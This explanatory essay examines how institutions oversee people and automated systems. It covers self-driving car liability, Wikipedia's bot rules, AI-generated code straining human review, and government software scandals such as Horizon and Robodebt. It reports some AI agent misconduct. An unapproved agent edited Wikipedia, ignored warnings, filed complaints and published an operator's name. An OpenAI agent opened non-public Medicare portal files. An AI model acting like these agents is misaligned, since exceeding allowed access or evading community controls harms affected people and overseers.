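Deaths are too rare to show yet whether driverless fleets are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year in roughly 3.3 trillion miles, or 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. At the average American rate, that distance would result in about 0.75 deaths, so a fleet no safer than average would still have a 47 percent chance of having none.

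Even if Waymo's figures are right, they don't show that the DMV was wrong about freeways. A fleet can crash less often than people overall and still keep making one dangerous mistake. The department based its order on the mistake recurring after a supposed fix, not on a comparison with human drivers, who also crash into construction zones. A comparison would help it decide how good the cars have to be before they return to freeways. Demanding that they never enter a closure could keep them off even if they had become much safer than the human drivers who replaced them.

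### Britain's answer: decide beforehand

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a car goes on the road. A vehicle can count as self-driving only if the government authorises it, and a named organisation, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how it drives. This is usually the manufacturer or software developer. The safety principles behind authorisation must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets.

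Some of these cars will still have a person who can take over. While the car drives itself, she can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, although she remains responsible for things like insurance. If the car asks her to take control, she becomes responsible for the driving once a set transition period has passed. This protects her from becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over, provided the period is long enough for someone who may have been reading or watching a film to take over safely. Pilots' reaction times were misjudged on the 737 MAX, which is a good reason to test the period with ordinary drivers and several alarms going off.

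A car without such a person needs a licensed operator, who must oversee its journeys and deal with problems. Regulators can fine the responsible companies, order them to correct a fault, or suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It can be a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, the kind of misconduct the DMV suspected at Cruise. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does for aircraft.

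California also decides some of this in advance, since a manufacturer needs a permit and insurance, and must certify that its cars can follow traffic law. Because there are only a few robotaxi companies, police can easily tell whom to contact. But Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, points out in Popular Science that one company could develop the driving system, another could install it and a third could buy the cars. The British approach is better suited to that market, because one organisation must accept responsibility for the driving before the cars can operate.

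Britain has had far less chance than California to find out whether its rules work. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for small commercial pilots before then. California's rules have more gaps, but the DMV has already applied them to a large fleet.

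## Wikipedia, software teams and AI laboratories: people and agents in one workplace

Britain will require an organisation to accept responsibility for a driverless car before the car goes on the road. Wikipedia has long had a similar rule for bots, which are programs that edit articles without a person deciding on each change. Volunteers have run bots on the English Wikipedia since 2002, when one called rambot turned census data into short articles about American towns. Volunteers also check each other's edits, so Wikipedia has overseen people and machines together for more than two decades.

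### Permission for bots

Wikipedia's bot policy sets high standards for bots because they can edit faster than people, get less scrutiny per edit and may cause severe disruption if they malfunction. Anyone who wants to run a bot must be an editor in good standing with experience of the task, and must file a public request that explains precisely what the bot will do and shows that other editors want it done. The Bot Approvals Group, a group of volunteers with programming experience, usually allows a short trial first. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, other editors comment, and the group approves or declines the task.

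One editor compares this approval to a driving licence, which doesn't give anyone the right to run people over. Approval is narrower than a driving licence because it covers a single task, and a completely new task usually needs another request.

An approved Wikipedia bot edits from a separate account whose name usually ends in "Bot". The account's page must identify the operator's account, and the operator has to answer questions about the bot and repair any damage it does. By convention, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. Unless its task is urgent, it should run slowly enough for people to review its edits.

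If a bot goes wrong, other editors can often stop it with a button on its page. Otherwise, one of Wikipedia's roughly 800 administrators, trusted volunteers with extra powers, can block its account. Editors can also ask the community to re-examine the bot's approval, which may lead to new conditions or revocation.

The policy keeps bots away from most work that requires judgement. For example, a bot may not correct spelling without supervision, because some misspellings belong in the article and nobody can list them all in advance. Bots that undo vandalism are an exception, since the community has accepted that they sometimes undo a good edit. In Ashby's terms, Wikipedia controls its bots mainly by limiting the variety of things they do. This method suits an AI agent that writes articles poorly, because almost every edit it makes requires judgement.

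### Checks on people

Any person can edit most Wikipedia articles without approval, and other volunteers check the edits afterwards. Some patrol new articles and recent changes, undo bad edits and leave warnings on the editor's talk page, where users discuss her work with her. If she persists, an administrator can block her, but she can usually still use her talk page to ask a different administrator to lift the block.

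Wikipedia's software hides approved bots' edits from the list of recent changes by default, so patrollers can spend their time reviewing edits by people. This works well as long as a bot's behavior in its approval trial reliably indicates what it will do later.

Wikipedia holds people and bots to the same standard of results. Administrators can block an account that makes mass edits with errors an attentive person would not make, whether the edits came from a bot, a script or an unaided human. Wikipedia also publicly records every edit by every account, which is close to the equal measurement that Hardoon wants. This is less intrusive than recording a caseworker all day, because editors choose when to take part and most use pseudonyms.

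### What the bots did to each other and to newcomers

Bots made about 15 percent of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions in 2014, according to *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), by Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues. They also found that over ten years the average bot on the English Wikipedia undid other bots' edits 105 times, whereas the average person undid other people's edits three times. However, the average bot also makes far more edits than the average person. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined what the bots were doing and found that most of these reversals were routine maintenance. For example, one bot may update a link after someone renames a page, and another may update it again after the next renaming. An overseer who only counted reversals would have wrongly concluded that the bots were in conflict.

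In an earlier paper, *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Geiger and Halfaker studied four periods in 2011 when ClueBot NG, a bot that uses machine learning to undo vandalism, stopped working. Editors and other tools still eventually undid the bad edits, but took almost twice as long. Wikipedia could cope because it still had people who knew how to do the bot's job.

Automated patrolling also appears to have discouraged newcomers. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) examined why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia fell after 2007. It found that experienced editors were rejecting more contributions from well-meaning newcomers, often with semi-automated tools, and that newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. The data are observational, so the tools may not explain the whole decline. But patrollers start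 out as new editors, so a system that drives newcomers away while catching vandalism will eventually have fewer patrollers.

### An agent without an approved operator

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent listed three articles it had written. One was about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors.

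The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that patrollers recognised the account's writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account replied that it was an AI agent and posted a statement taking responsibility for the accuracy of its content. Nobody had approved it as a bot, and an editor blocked it. The statement helped little, because editors needed a person who would repair the articles and could face consequences for errors.

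A few days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose was. The agent posted a long answer that named its supposed operator, then complained that another editor had been uncivil and had harassed it. Wikipedia then withdrew the agent's access to the talk page, and the agent published its complaints on a blog.

The patrol worked, since it found the agent within days and the articles did little damage. The appeal process worked less well. Gizmodo notes that editors discussed at length how to handle the account, although the decision to block it looks fairly simple. Talk-page appeals protect people whom an administrator may have treated unfairly. An agent can write complaints with almost no effort, while a volunteer has to spend time reading each one. Wikipedia could require the operator to appeal from her own account, so that she also has to spend some time.

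The agent also disclosed a name, which was a problem because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity. Editors couldn't easily tell whether the name was correct, or whether any human was responsible for publishing it. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) later identified the operator as a technology executive. The bot policy normally avoids this problem by linking a bot to its operator's account, which can be pseudonymous, so that editors have someone to contact. This works only if the operator registers the bot.

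On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which had ignored warnings, and blocked it too. By then they had spent a month debating how to deal with agents, in a thread of more than 140 comments. Some argued that the rule on bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that people noticed the older bots because of their speed and volume, while an agent can edit at a human pace. The second group has the better argument, since a rule about mass edits does little to identify an account that makes six plausible changes a day.

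### The rule of March 2026

Wikipedia had already restricted AI-generated text. In August 2025, editors allowed quick deletion of articles that an AI system had obviously written. Under a November 2025 guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, editors should not use large language models to generate new articles from scratch.

The March 2026 guideline goes further and prohibits using these models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and, under additional rules, to translate articles from other languages. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Information Age, citing 404 Media, gives the vote as 40 to 2. One editor told 404 Media that the mood had shifted from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry",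 according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026).

Editors who enforce the rule can't rely on style alone, because some people write like a language model. Under the guideline, they should consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and look at the writer's other recent activity before they impose sanctions. This is fair to people and catches bad text regardless of who wrote it. But it takes much longer than glancing at the prose, since someone has to open the cited sources and compare them with the article.

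Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human editor. Suppose an agent adds a paragraph every ten minutes and a volunteer needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking a day's additions would take 24 hours of volunteer time, or 12 volunteers working two hours each. Wikipedia can't hire more reviewers, so it has to stop the agent early or make each check faster.

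Wikipedia has used a filter to flag possible AI-generated text since December 2025, and since September 2026 it has warned editors when they paste text containing a chatbot's metadata. The warning should help with people who don't know the rule, but it is less relevant to agents, which have no reason to be surprised by it.

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP that agents could alert editors to obscure news, but that he wouldn't trust them to edit directly (*Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). That would keep the volunteers in charge of every change, although they would also have to read the alerts.

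### A company that doubled its output

A software company can solve the registration problem more easily than Wikipedia because it decides which agents may work on its code. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes become part of the product. The company's main difficulty is that AI tools can produce these requests much faster than people can read them.

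The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a public goal of doubling productivity within a year by adopting AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company shared its records but took no part in the analysis. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

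The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Average monthly spending per developer on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

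It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with colleagues' output in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, most of which came gradually as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither of them statistically significant at the usual level. Reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

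The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on tool budgets, managers who strongly encouraged adoption, and a lot of new code. Adoption raised output by about 44 percent in newer parts of the codebase but only 12 percent in older parts, where the increase could have been due to chance. He and his colleagues therefore call their results an "upper envelope", which shows roughly how large the gains can get under good conditions, not what an average company should expect. That term applies to the productivity gains, and a company with smaller gains could still have worse oversight if it had fewer reviewers or left old, complicated code to its agents.

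### Who read the code

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because the company had more developers. The number of people who reviewed them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
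| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing over this period, but the share of pull requests they reviewed fell because the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. At the rates in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

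Most of that effort went into approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. These approvals don't prove approval fatigue, since she may have read each pull request carefully, but they leave no evidence of what she checked.

The company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. Sending less work to people cleared the queue and shortened the average wait, but it did not make human review faster. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

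Reviewers gave AI-authored code at least as much attention as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, both kinds were about equally likely to get a human review. The AI-authored ones received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to finish after the first human review. So the growth in AI-authored code seems to have reduced the checks on all code, including what people wrote themselves. An institution that adds agents to a shared review queue should expect the same effect on its oversight of staff.

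### Whether quality suffered

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the share of pull requests the company merged as essentially flat, but it fell gradually from 91 to 85 percent, so the share that failed to merge rose noticeably, from 9 to 15 percent. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient or a program has replaced them.

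Reversals after merging are better evidence, because they mean someone has found a problem in the product. Reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reversals made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-authored code with a bug fix than with a new feature, which suggests that they were doing more work in general rather than repairing the AI's mistakes.

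These results count against the fear that unreviewed code would quickly break the product, but they don't rule out slower damage. A change is reversed only if someone notices the fault, and the data don't include security flaws, service failures or how hard the code will be to change later. If fewer people have read the code, fewer will know where to look when it fails. The automated reviewers may have caught many errors, but researchers have only begun to test how well such tools work.

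The company's target counted merged pull requests but did not measure the quality of review. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people will neglect the part of the job that nobody measures, and the decline in commented reviews is consistent with that. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes humans review and how thoroughly, alongside the target for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. That is sensible, since correcting a typo on a help page needs less attention than changing how customers log in.

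### Open-source maintainers

Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers. Their maintainers lack a company's control over who submits work and its money to hire reviewers. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that many devices use to transfer data. In *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025), he wrote that about a fifth of the security reports curl received that year were worthless AI-generated text, and only about one in 20 described a real vulnerability.

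Curl received only about two reports a week, but each one occupied three or four members of its seven-person security team for at least half an hour. The team, mostly volunteers with other jobs, spent at least three or four hours a week on them. In January 2026, Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying rewards for reports. This could discourage AI-generated reports because the people submitting them wanted the money, but it also took the reward away from honest researchers.

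Larger datasets show that many pull requests from AI agents get little recorded review, but they do not measure how overloaded maintainers feel. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments on the rest. Maintainers may have read some of the pull requests that had no recorded review, so 61 percent is an upper limit on the share that nobody looked at.

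*On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at changes that people made with AI help. Among those that projects merged, 79 percent had received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. If the changes were equally risky, these contributors' changes should have received more scrutiny, because they know less about what a change might break. But they may have worked on easier tasks.

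### Code at the AI developers

AI laboratories supervise people and agents while building the next generation of agents, so a fault that review misses could end up in systems that many other institutions use. The laboratories report how much of their code AI writes, but these figures are hard for outsiders to check because they mostly concern private code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) instead used project records to measure code review. It covers 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organisations with notable AI projects, which together merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter.

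At the start of 2024, the paper's detection methods found no AI-written pull requests. By the end of the study, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The real share is probably higher, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

Human review generally declined as the evidence of AI use grew. In the typical quarter, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by another person was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people more than a general neglect of AI-written code.

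The paper also tracked contributors it calls fleet operators, which suggests people who run many agents at once. The share of their pull requests that other people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30 percent later. Among projects that were active throughout, the share fell only to 40 percent, so part of the larger drop came from changes in which projects the study counted. Even the smaller drop is worrying, because these contributors' work probably depends most on someone else noticing an agent's mistake.

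Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, including on code with no sign of AI use. By the end, that code received about as few comments as AI-assisted code. Some of it may have been written by AI without a label, but the pattern also fits what happened at the company that doubled its output, where more AI code meant less human attention for everyone's work. A laboratory that measures only how well it reviews its agents would miss this, so it should separately track how much of its employees' own code another person still reads.

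## Public agencies: cases where oversight of people and machines failed together

When staff at a software company stop reading each other's code, the company may still hear about faults from its customers. Public agencies in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands heard from many people about faults in automated systems, but pursued some of those people for debt or fraud. Official inquiries later examined all three cases.

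Britain's Post Office used accounting software, Australia's welfare department used a program that compared two income figures, and the Dutch tax administration used a model to rank benefit applications by risk. None of these systems was a modern AI agent, so the inquiries are much better evidence of what institutions do when a machine's record conflicts with a person's account than of how AI agents behave.

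### Horizon and the subpostmasters

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices. From 1999, the Post Office made them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. If a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. It also investigated many of these cases and prosecuted them itself in England and Wales, so it both relied on Horizon to run its business and used Horizon's figures in court.

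Horizon had faults that could show shortfalls when no money was missing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before. The average rose from about eight a year to more than 50. The Post Office could have checked some of the shortfalls against bank records and customers' receipts to test whether better accounting was exposing thefts that paper records had hidden.

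The Post Office had plenty of reasons to check whether Horizon was reliable. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The next year, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that made branch figures disagree, and warned in their notes that it could affect court cases about Horizon's reliability. The Post Office later hired independent investigators, Second Sight, but dismissed them in 2015. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office then spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving in court that Horizon was to blame. The subpostmasters won in 2019.

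The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) heard from 298 witnesses over 226 days of hearings. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded in the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, that senior and more junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors (Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*). He also saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them (The Independent, *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*).

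An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions together in May 2024, which was possible because the cases had a common cause. Holding individuals responsible has taken much longer. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reports that police were waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report before recommending charges. In June 2026, the inquiry did not expect to publish it before September. The inquiry's chair also had no effective way to make the Post Office's former chief lawyer testify, because she lived in Australia.

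### The presumption that a computer works

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, an approach that the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) traces back more than two decades. The prosecution can rely on a computer's figure without first proving that the software is reliable. A defendant who disputes the figure has to point to some evidence of a fault. For a subpostmaster, the best evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs, which she could not search and might not have known about.

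Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section on the advice of the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, and courts went back to presuming that computers work properly, as Computer Weekly explains. The repeal took effect in 2000, as Horizon was spreading to Post Office branches.

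A computer system can be right almost all the time and still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year among 120,000 balances. If eight subpostmasters a year actually steal, 12 of the 20 people with unexplained shortfalls are innocent. The court needs to know what share of shortfalls come from software faults, which is 60 percent in this example, and the error rate across all balances does not show that.

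In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. According to the Expert Witness Institute, it wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but to exclude evidence that a device merely records. Horizon shows why this line is hard to draw, because it recorded transactions at the counter and then used them to calculate how much cash a branch should hold.

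National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports the government's concern that making prosecutors prove every device reliable could slow trials. Computer Weekly reports that the professional body BCS told the ministry the presumption was increasingly unfit for purpose, while the judge from the main Horizon trial saw no simple replacement. A workable compromise would be to keep the presumption for undisputed evidence but require prosecutors to disclose error logs, known faults and records of remote changes when a defendant gives a reason to doubt the computer evidence. This would add little work in most cases and would have helped the subpostmasters a great deal.

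The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry still listed it as closed, and Parliament does not appear to have replaced the presumption. The government that asked for the evidence had left office by then, so the timing of any reform is even less certain.

### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a programme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had actually earned in that fortnight. But the tax office's income figures covered the whole year. The department spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and treated any difference from what a person had reported as a possible debt.

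Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights, she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If earning A$1,000 a fortnight would disqualify her from the benefit, the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

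She would then have to disprove the debt. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people searching for payslips and bank statements from years earlier. The department had the power to demand those documents itself, and they would have been a better source than the average. Instead, the scheme moved the work and the burden of proof to people who often had little money and no lawyer.

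Before the scheme began, officials warned that it would need a change in the law. The legal journal LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, raised this repeatedly in January and February 2015. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would calculate debts by averaging income. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, so the rulings remained unpublished and it kept using the method on other people.

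The scheme also faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. In 2017, Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who later analysed the data for the royal commission, warned about income averaging. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking, "they can't possibly have done that". The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful.

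In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at a minimum of A$1.76 billion and the number of people affected at about 433,000. In a statement titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia gave a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims and also blamed the previous government.

The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concludes that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on the "dishonesty and collusion" behind the scheme. In a sealed chapter, she referred individuals for possible civil and criminal prosecution.

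### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model trained on past applications to score new applications for childcare allowance by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials reviewing an application had no information about why its score was high.

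Harsh enforcement made the consequences of selection much worse. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the tax administration could reclaim the entire allowance for the year. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 but could not document €200 of her own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they could also refuse her an ordinary payment plan.

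The scores and the strict rules reinforced each other. Officials checked high-scoring families more often, and the rules made it likely that they would find a missing document and reclaim a large sum. This could look like proof that the model had found fraudsters. If the administration then used those cases as examples of incorrect applications, the model would learn to select more families like them. A random sample of applications, judged by the same standard, would have helped officials tell whether high-scoring families made more mistakes or were only checked more.

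In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families whose allowances the tax administration had stopped. That year, a legal adviser inside the administration wrote that it should compensate parents in the same case, but managers did not follow her advice. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, so parents who appealed often lost.

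A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### One record used to judge the other

In each case, an institution used a machine's output to judge a person and did too little to check that output against other evidence. When a subpostmaster's cash didn't match Horizon's balance, the Post Office trusted the balance. The Australian department gave more weight to an income average than to a recipient's own fortnightly reports. Dutch officials looked at documents, but they used the score to choose whose documents to look at, and they didn't learn enough from other families to judge whether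 the score was accurate.

A source is independent if it would probably still be right when the record in question is wrong. A customer's bank statement would qualify, but another report drawn from the Horizon database would not, because it could repeat the same fault. For Robodebt, officials could have asked employers for payslips in a random sample of cases before sending any demands. If only 5 percent of the calculated debts were wrong, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong debt.

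Complaints can also provide independent information, but the three institutions often treated them as evidence of misconduct. A subpostmaster who reported a shortfall might be investigated for theft, and a parent who could not produce a receipt might be suspected of fraud. This risk gave others a reason to pay without complaining, so fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, worked badly. Subpostmasters also became a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they did not control.

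The Post Office treated each complaint about Horizon as a separate case of wrongdoing and told some subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with the system. This hid the similarity between reports from unconnected branches, which was a strong sign of a shared fault. Journalists and campaigners eventually put the cases together, which the Post Office could have done years earlier with its own helpline records. An institution that oversees both people and software should send complaints to someone who can search for common causes and who doesn't decide whether to punish the person complaining.

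### Different faults need different repairs

The software was defective only in the British case. In Australia it largely did what the department had designed it to do, so it could have passed a test for programming errors. The department needed to test whether the averaging rule was accurate and lawful. In the Netherlands, a fair model would have distributed the checks better, but parents would still have had to repay thousands of euros because of small mistakes.

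The cases also differ in what officials knew. Some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about bugs while prosecutions continued. Australian officials knew of a legal objection before Cabinet approved Robodebt. The Dutch administration's legal adviser told her superiors that it had treated parents wrongly. People inside these institutions already had the information and either did not act on it or did not pass it on, so more monitoring software would not have solved these problems.

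Independent information still helps in these cases if it goes to someone outside the chain of command. A manager can suppress an internal memo more easily than findings that an auditor has already sent to parliament. This is one reason to keep investigators separate from regulators, as aviation does. But the outside body must also be willing to disagree. Dutch courts were independent of the tax administration, yet for years they upheld the rule that caused much of the harm.

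Divided responsibility, known as the problem of many hands, made it easier to avoid acting. In Australia, one department handled welfare policy, another ran the programme, the tax office supplied income data and ministers took the proposal to Cabinet. Each could assume that somebody else had settled the legal question. That assumption would have been harder to maintain if one named official had been required to state that the method was lawful and attach the legal advice. However, the royal commission's findings of dishonesty suggest that a signature alone would not have been enough.

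### The Medicare portal

In 2026, Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, had to deal with an AI agent that opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, an internal OpenAI system researching medical spending, lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

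Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The dates below are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the incident after reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security reports at Services Australia |
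| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, rate its impact as low and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review |

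The incident took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not document it for up to 54 of those days, then waited at least 29 more before telling anyone in the Australian government. The government's internal delay was nine days. The government should read urgent emails sooner, but that would have removed only a small part of the total delay.

As in the earlier cases, the overseer depended on a record it could not easily check. Australia first learned of the agent's actions from OpenAI, the company that ran it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Services Australia then searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI described. This was a useful independent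 check, but it began only after OpenAI had told the agency about the incident.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more of the facts first. He also said that staff had seen the incident as technical and so wanted to contact technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He apologised and promised to notify affected parties sooner, even with partial information. By then, real-time monitoring had helped the company tell New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

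The government also had reasons to control the news. The documents show that the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. One of the minister's staff suggested consulting the AI Safety Institute partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". The prime minister announced the breach within two weeks of receiving the news, so these messages don't show a cover-up, but they do show why neither the company nor the affected agency should have sole control over who finds out.

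In November the Australian government announced plans for mandatory incident reporting and an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Legislation is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The promise of mandatory reporting is somewhat firmer than the advice behind it, which was to "consider" such a requirement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

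OpenAI seems unlikely to face a penalty for the June incident. Federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government has not published the full review, so outsiders cannot check the deputy prime minister's claim that it showed Australia's cybersecurity protections were very good.

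A legal duty to report would shorten the delay after a developer discovers an incident, but it would not reveal incidents the developer misses. A regulator would need its own evidence to estimate how many those are. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, agencies find ten through their own logs, and six appear on both lists. Developers reported six of the ten incidents that agencies found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is roughly 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two lists contain 34 different incidents, so about 16 remain undetected. The true total is higher if the same conspicuous incidents are easiest for both groups to detect.

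### What inquiries leave out

Governments set up inquiries after things have gone badly wrong, so inquiry reports can't show how often oversight fails. Suppose ten out of 1,000 agencies have a scandal, and inquiries find that all ten lacked an independent check on their software. If 900 of the other 990 agencies also lacked one, the scandal rate among agencies without the check is 10 in 910, or 1.1 percent. At that rate, the 90 agencies with the check would have about one scandal, so the absence of any is only weak evidence that the check prevents scandals.

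Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer. A large agency receives many complaints about its computers, some of them mistaken, and an inquiry concentrates on those that turned out to be right. This is a reasonable defence for a manager who received a single vague report, but not much of one for the Post Office, whose staff had discussed specific bugs and their possible effect on trials.

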